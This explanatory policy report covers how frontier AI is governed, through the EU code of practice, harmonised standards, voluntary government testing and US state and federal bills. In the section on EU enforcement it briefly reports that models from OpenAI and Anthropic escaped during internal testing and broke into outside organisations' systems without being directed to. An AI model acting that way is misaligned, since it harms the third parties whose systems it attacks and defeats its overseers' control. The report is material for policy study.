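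The AI Office organised the drafting, which began in September 2024. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access. The final text appeared in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

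Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern general-purpose models broadly. The safety and security chapter applies only to the riskiest ones, and a developer that follows it goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework must define levels of risk and say which levels the company will accept.
2. For each model it examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
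3. It tests the model and adds safeguards and security. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally take part, with exceptions.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that sets out the evidence for that judgment.
5. After release it keeps watching, and it reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Much of the code, including its if-then structure, comes from the companies' own frameworks. The code adds a regulator that receives the documents. Wang and colleagues had criticized the White House commitments for being vague, for applying the same requirements to very different companies, and for giving the public no way to check them. The code does much better on the first two problems but does less about the third, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most.

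OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the code. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which in EU law comes from harmonised standards.

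The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to inspect, restrict and fine did not begin until 2 August 2026. A developer does not commit an offence by ignoring the code, so the Commission has to show a breach of the Act.

The summer's escapes will probably test how far that reaches. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

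Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. The code commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and both companies signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend a law to activities the law leaves out. If the companies win this point, the EU's rules will cover what developers sell but miss much of what happens inside their laboratories, where the most capable models are kept for their first months.

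### Voluntary testing by governments

Government testing falls between company promises and binding regulation, because officials examine the model themselves but the developer can still refuse to take part. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute that access. Anthropic gave the institute pre-release access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

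In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to run safety tests and share the results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (PPC Land). The US institute's voluntary testing agreements stayed in effect, and the number of developers taking part rose from two to five in 2026. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

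Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. In May he backed away from one version of an executive order over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and he signed another on 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, Mondaq reports. The National Security Agency runs the tests against classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

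Mondaq's analysis suggests that participation may become close to compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. This is plausible, since the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only ten days after Trump signed the order, which gives other developers reason to cooperate. The pressure is odd, though, because nobody has published a standard that developers could follow to avoid such treatment.

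### Do soft rules prepare hard ones or postpone them?

Optimists see soft rules as a way for companies and officials to find out what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. In its *Democratic governance* paper, OpenAI argues for agreeing on basic safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve. Anthropic says that its policy and those of its competitors helped inform the EU code and the laws in California and New York. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the code and laws clearly resemble the companies' policies, and CSIS independently found that the state bills that passed were the ones closest to industry practice.

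The same finding supports the pessimists. If legislators enact only what companies already do, the companies in effect decide how strict the law can be. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments to act, and it now concedes that this mostly did not happen. In the United States, a voluntary review replaced a requirement to share test results. But it is hard to prove that any promise stopped a law. Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023, and might well have passed none even if the White House had never asked for commitments.

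Once promises become law, developers have a reason to promise less in the documents that regulators can enforce. California, for example, can now fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) describes its version as applying the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation may be routine legal practice, but it may also leave the more ambitious promises outside the reach of regulators, where the company can change them as freely as before.

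Soft rules seem to help most when a binding duty already has a date. While companies waited for the AI Act to apply, the Commission ran the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for complying early, and then the drafting of the code. Companies could bargain over how to meet a duty that was already coming. The June order in the United States is not tied to any such date. The law firm King & Spalding thought the reaction in Congress suggested that the order might be only a first step. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a draft bill, released within days by a bipartisan group in the House, that would make frameworks and outside checks compulsory for large developers. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and the powers it gives CAISI would expire after three years too.

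## How technical standards are written and given legal force

Only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act; signing the EU's code of practice does not. The EU has one such standard for AI so far, EN 18286 on quality management, which gained legal force on 14 October 2026. It applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so it does not directly address frontier models. It is still the best available example of how private committees turn a European AI law into detailed instructions, and of how their delays affect the law.

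### What the presumption of conformity does

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described this system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, including procedures for testing, data and record-keeping, but gives little detail on what makes those procedures adequate.

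Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a standard, it has to interpret Article 17 itself, and it learns whether its interpretation is right only when an authority checks. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the company can follow the standard instead. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide, explains that only the mandatory clauses count, which are those that use the word "shall". If the company meets them, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover.

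According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only those matches. An authority with good evidence can still rebut the presumption. The company may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, though that takes more work and leaves it less certain of the result.

Private organisations write harmonised standards, which gain legal effect in the EU only once the European Commission cites them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated these standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

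### EN 18286 from request to citation

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on nearly the same subject, came out that December. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work. But the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a specialist's account of the European draft. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

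ISO's management standards and the AI Act define risk differently. The ISO standards treat it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For the company with the hiring software, a lawsuit that scares off customers is a risk in ISO's sense. Under the Act, the risk is that qualified people miss out on jobs because of their sex or origin, whether or not anyone sues. A company with a good legal department could manage the lawsuit risk well without changing its software, and the risk of discrimination would remain.

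ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation choose controls from a list. Smith points out that a harmonised standard cannot leave that choice to the provider, because a presumption of compliance would mean little if each provider could choose which requirements to meet.

So JTC 21 wrote its own standard. It got approval for the project in October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request. Annexes map the European standard's structure onto ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so companies already using either can build on what they have.

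The Commission closely watches the drafting of the standards but does not write them. Seven of its officials have registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then under way and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

The draft of EN 18286 went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025. National standards bodies had 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026, to vote and comment. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade union and consumer bodies, could also comment. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

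The whole process took almost 41 months, but JTC 21 needed only 24 of them to get from an approved project to a cited standard. Much of the remaining time passed before anyone had decided that Europe needed its own text.

### What the standard covers and leaves out

The CEN-CENELEC draft *prEN 18286* sets out how a company should organise its work. It begins with how the company identifies the legal requirements that apply to it, plans its compliance and keeps documents, then covers the duties of management. As Smith notes, "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises people who expect it to mean a good product.

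The company with the hiring software would need written procedures for examining and testing the software before, during and after development, including how often to do so. It would also need procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data, for monitoring the software once employers use it, and for reporting serious incidents. It would have to say which managers are responsible for each of these. Most providers of high-risk systems then check their own compliance, but certain biometric systems have to go to an outside assessor.

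CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". A company could follow all of EN 18286, which covers quality management, and still sell software that ranks women below equally qualified men, because the standard does not say how much bias is too much or how to measure it. Those questions fall under other articles of the AI Act, whose standards do not exist yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the standards for the other nine of the ten requested areas as still in development.

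| Missing standard | Article of the Act | What it would have to settle for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which harms to applicants the company must look for, and how much risk may remain |
| Data governance | 10 | How to check the training data for bias |
| Logging | 12 | What the software must record so that someone can reconstruct a rejection |
| Transparency | 13 | What the company must tell employers about the software's limits |
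| Human oversight | 14 | How a recruiter can notice and overrule a bad ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (three areas) | 15 | How to measure errors, and how well the software must withstand odd or hostile input |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How an assessor checks the rest |

The gap is wider for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. The Act also allows harmonised standards for these models, with the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points developers to the code of practice instead. If a standard for frontier models took as long as the one for quality management, one requested today would gain legal force in spring 2030.

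### Why process standards come first

EN 18286 is a process standard, which specifies how an organisation should work. A performance standard specifies a result the product must achieve. For example, the American steamboat law of 1852 required a boiler to hold one and a half times its working pressure. Any inspector with a pump and a gauge could check that, and two inspectors would normally get the same answer.

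Most properties of AI systems have no equivalent gauge. To set a limit on bias in hiring software, a committee would have to choose which groups to compare, on whose applications, and by which measure. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and a system usually cannot satisfy all of them at once when the groups differ in the outcome it predicts. Choosing between them partly means deciding whose complaint matters more. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also requires tests that others can reproduce and that show compliance objectively. Such tests are hard to write for software that gives different answers on different days, or that its provider updates every few weeks.

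A committee that cannot agree on which test to use can still agree that a company must run one, record the result and name the person responsible. This is probably much of the reason the quality management standard came first. The drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which deal much more directly with how a system performs, were among those running late.

The checklist says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. EN 18286 has many rules about the company, but so does Article 17.

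Starting with process standards has a real drawback, since buyers may take a certificate for good management as a sign of a safe product. It can also help prepare for performance standards, because companies that must test and keep records will produce data on which tests work. But somebody has to collect and compare those records before they can help a committee agree on a common measure, giving AI the kind of shared evidence that the Franklin Institute's experiments provided for boilers. Without that work, a process standard can remain the only standard for years, while companies and assessors build their routines around it.

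### The missed deadlines and the shortcut

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver all the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what the organisations' *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the standard would skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

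According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), some of the committee's own members warned that involving fewer people and cutting steps would weaken consensus, on which standards bodies base their authority, and could have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders, and that they had consulted the bodies representing consumers, workers and small firms.

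The objectors had a good point about the skipped vote. When a standard skips it, JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. Companies would get a first version that still had any flaws commenters had pointed out, and if the Commission cited it, authorities would have to presume that whoever followed it complied. The Commission could refuse to cite a bad standard, but then skipping the vote would have saved no time. The choice of drafts made this worse. Skipping a vote makes sense when a committee broadly agrees, but CMS noted that consensus was proving particularly difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

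The six delayed drafts are the test of whether skipping the formal vote saves time, since EN 18286 went through one. All six were still in development on 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed making their start date depend on the standards. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available, or 12 months after for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Even if no such tools became available, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

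Parliament and the member states kept those two dates and dropped the link to the standards. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun. It delays those duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products, but does not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

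The European Union's postponement law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to delays in the standards and in the national authorities and assessment systems that were supposed to apply them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, had made the same argument, saying that without standards, guidance and authorities "compliance is not realistically possible". Small firms perhaps had the best claim to a delay, since they can least afford lawyers to interpret the Act. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

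If national authorities had started work in August 2026 with no standards, they would have been in a similar position to the boiler inspectors of 1838, who worked without criteria and made no measurable difference. Different countries might well have reached opposite conclusions about the same software.

Still, "not realistically possible" goes too far. The duties are in the Act itself, and a company can test its hiring software for bias without waiting for a European standard on how to do it. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, citing the value of industry's technical knowledge and of consensus, though it said it might issue guidance. These are good reasons to prefer standards once they exist, but weaker reasons for having nothing in the meantime.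 The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have compared the options, because it considered the amendments technical.

Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the wider package went far beyond targeted changes. The burden of the delay will fall on people whom high-risk systems harm between August 2026 and December 2027, and nobody has quantified that harm to compare it with the savings to business.

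Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, criticises the changes from the opposite side, as she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She argues that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time", and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Even if one disagrees with her view of the Act, she is right that setting a new date does not produce a standard.

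On balance, some delay was hard to avoid by summer 2026, and lawmakers improved on the Commission's plan by fixing the dates. The Commission would have tied the start of the legal duties to the standards being ready, so companies with people on the drafting committees could have put off their own duties for a while by being slow to agree. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA had asked for a start one full year after the standards were in place. With fixed dates, a late standard hurts companies too, because they face the duty without the presumption of conformity. That gives them a reason to finish on time, but only if they believe the dates will hold. Lawmakers have already postponed the law once because standards were missing, so they will find it harder to refuse another delay if the same thing happens in 2027.

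### Who sits on the committees

It is hard for outsiders to learn who is on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, tried to establish the members' affiliations and found that 55 percent of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from academia and 9 percent represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on its findings.

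The Commission cites a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same people sorted in the same way. The label "independent" may explain some of the gap, since it could include consultants with corporate clients. The experts who answered may also not be representative of the whole group. Outsiders can't resolve this, because the results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the membership list there doesn't give anyone's employer.

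The number of participants from each group probably matters less than the time they can spend on the work. A large technology company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, but one of them, the European Trade Union Confederation, gets about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, from machinery to AI. These organisations can comment but not vote, because the votes belong to the national standards bodies.

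Small firms and consumers do have some influence. The organisation for small firms leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning. Some industry presence is also unavoidable, as the Commission argues, because the work needs people who have built AI systems and because companies must use the result. The public evidence does not prove the complaint that industry dominates, but that evidence is thin because the committee's rules limit what is made public.

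Confidentiality rules cover both people and documents. Working documents must stay within the participating bodies. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal the identities or employers of others who took part. The public can see a draft through the national standards bodies at the enquiry stage, but by then the committee has made most of its choices. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the task group issues to keep outsiders informed, refers readers with detailed questions to their national body because the projects are confidential.

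Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public, as they are for the Commission's own expert groups. It relied on a 2024 judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, because people should be able to read the law that binds them.

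The Commission answered that the judgment covers finished standards and that a draft is not yet law. It also argued that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that the expert groups' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI. The objection to the ban is convincing, because a committee on AI without AI companies would write bad standards. But neither argument justifies keeping the list of participants secret, because nobody buys a standard for that list and publishing participants' employers would not exclude anyone.

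In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. The case record for the Commission's reply shows that she decided the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless made a non-binding request to the Commission for more transparency.

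Making standards faster may make the process less open. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for making a European standard from six years to four. EN 18286 already took less than four years, so the target would not by itself speed up the AI standards. A shorter process could help groups with few staff, which list the length and cost of procedures among their main difficulties. But it could also hurt them if standards bodies save time by giving the work to fewer people, as they did in October 2025.

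### The American and Chinese routes

The United States has no equivalent of citation in the Official Journal. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, just over two years after Congress ordered it to write one, and anyone can read it for free. The framework is also a process document, built around four tasks called govern, map, measure and manage. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave the framework some legal weight by offering a defence to certain companies that followed either it or ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.

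CAISI's access to the most capable models could help with the measurement problem that holds back performance standards. But the executive can quickly change the priorities of a body that answers to it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. European standards bodies are slower, partly because no single government can give them such an order.

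In China, companies help draft national standards under the direction of the state, which approves them and can make them mandatory. This process produced some numerical performance standards early. A 2024 document on generative AI from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent. The government had already decided which content to forbid, so the committee could write this test without negotiating over what counts as harm. Refusals are easy to count, but a developer can train a model on similar questions, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model handles requests that are not on the list.

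## How American frontier AI laws grew from disclosure to audits

American states began to regulate frontier developers before there were agreed technical standards for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A state can enforce such a law immediately because it holds each developer to that developer's own framework. But a framework may set low or vague standards, and lawmakers have since begun to add outside checks.

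### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much more demanding than anything that later passed. In 2024 the legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill also dealt with the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

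Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The Assembly's analysts called the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because lawmakers may act too late if they wait for proof of a danger but may write the wrong rule if they act early.

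A disclosure law avoids part of the dilemma because it makes developers produce evidence. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the safety framework, it requires developers to publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

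SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing project. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the rule on unreasonable risk and the new board. An early version of SB 53 still required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that clause. California had stopped trying to judge whether a model was safe enough to use, and would instead mainly check whether developers kept promises they had written themselves.

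### New York and Illinois

New York went through the same process in a single bill. An early draft of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill was signed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the top penalty to $3 million, but New York's law included the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped.

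Law firms disagree about the thresholds in New York's final law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law sets a catastrophic risk threshold of 100 people and covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) says New York's thresholds are the same as California's. Latham & Watkins is probably right, because the other figures match the bill before it was amended.

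Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind. Most of the Act follows the California and New York laws, but from January 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

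Illinois could add this duty with fairly little extra work for developers because the two earlier laws had already made them write frameworks and keep records. Latham & Watkins tells its clients that their existing compliance programmes will need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Act. Layering is supposed to work this way, with each duty making the next easier to meet. But Illinois's framework requirement also does not start until January 2028, so the first audit reports may not appear until late that year or 2029.

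The three state laws now differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit one year after enactment |
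| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties begin at | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
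| Independent audit | None | None | Annual | Annual, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### The first year of SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a compliance record, and much of that record is not public. The most visible dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving at that level. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the framework's wording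 was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

To settle the question, a court would have to decide what OpenAI meant by a sentence in its own document. Because the state has to prove a violation, vague wording protects the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites cases in which developers have "allegedly reinterpreted self-set safety requirements" as a reason for government to set the standards. ARI is campaigning for stricter rules, but the Codex dispute supports its point whichever side was right.

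Outsiders cannot easily follow enforcement. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the office does not have to announce investigations, so a case may stay unknown until it reaches court. Incident reports are confidential, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals from 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million, only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer's heavier duties begin, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

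### Three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below.

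Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The top tier, "very large" developers, covers companies that over 36 months took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

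A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a framework nor an audit, however capable its models were. The state laws have a similar but larger gap because they test only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's test for that judgment, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The test is awkward because the more useful a model is, the more danger the IVO has to accept. It also requires somebody to estimate the benefits, which boiler inspectors never had to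 do for steam travel.

The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report from the government. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report again within a week. The bill does not plainly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although later regulations could.

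A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write those regulations and would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These minimums may be the bill's most important addition to the state laws. They address the weakness in the Codex dispute, because developers would no longer decide alone what their frameworks must contain.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers the Act covers, but could not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold. A developer that stayed just below that threshold would have no duties under the Act, not even incident reporting.

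*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no budget beyond fees to cover registration costs. An official with a handful of staff would have to write three sets of rules in six months, license the IVOs and read every incident report.

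### The power to suspend a model

The July bill also revives, in a different form, SB 1047's idea that someone must be able to turn a model off. If an IVO finds, for example, that a model used inside a company could carry out a huge cyberattack with no human direction, and judges the risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and in urgent cases can do so without warning the company first.

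This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and issue a decision within another 30 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

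Developers have reason to worry about this power. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, so the government could halt a company's main product for six weeks on a preliminary judgment. The trigger is also broad. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not close. A court reviewing a final order might well read "imminent" more strictly.

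The opposite failure, inaction, is at least as likely, since nothing obliges the Secretary to act. Only IVOs have a duty to warn of danger, and only the very largest developers have to retain an IVO. If a smaller developer reported that it had lost control of a model, the report would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass it on.

The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the administration would have needed a different justification for using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The restriction would give developers some protection against arbitrary treatment, but would leave the decision to one cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

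A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it the same week, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). SB 1047 had a similar clause, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Neither a shutdown order nor a shutdown switch would help much once a developer had published a model's weights for anyone to download.

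### Incident reports without investigators

Incident reporting is supposed to help all developers learn from one company's failure. The developer has to notice the event, decide whether it meets the legal definition and report it on time. Officials then have to find out why it happened and tell other developers how to avoid it. American frontier AI laws set out the developer's duties in detail but provide for very little of the officials' work.

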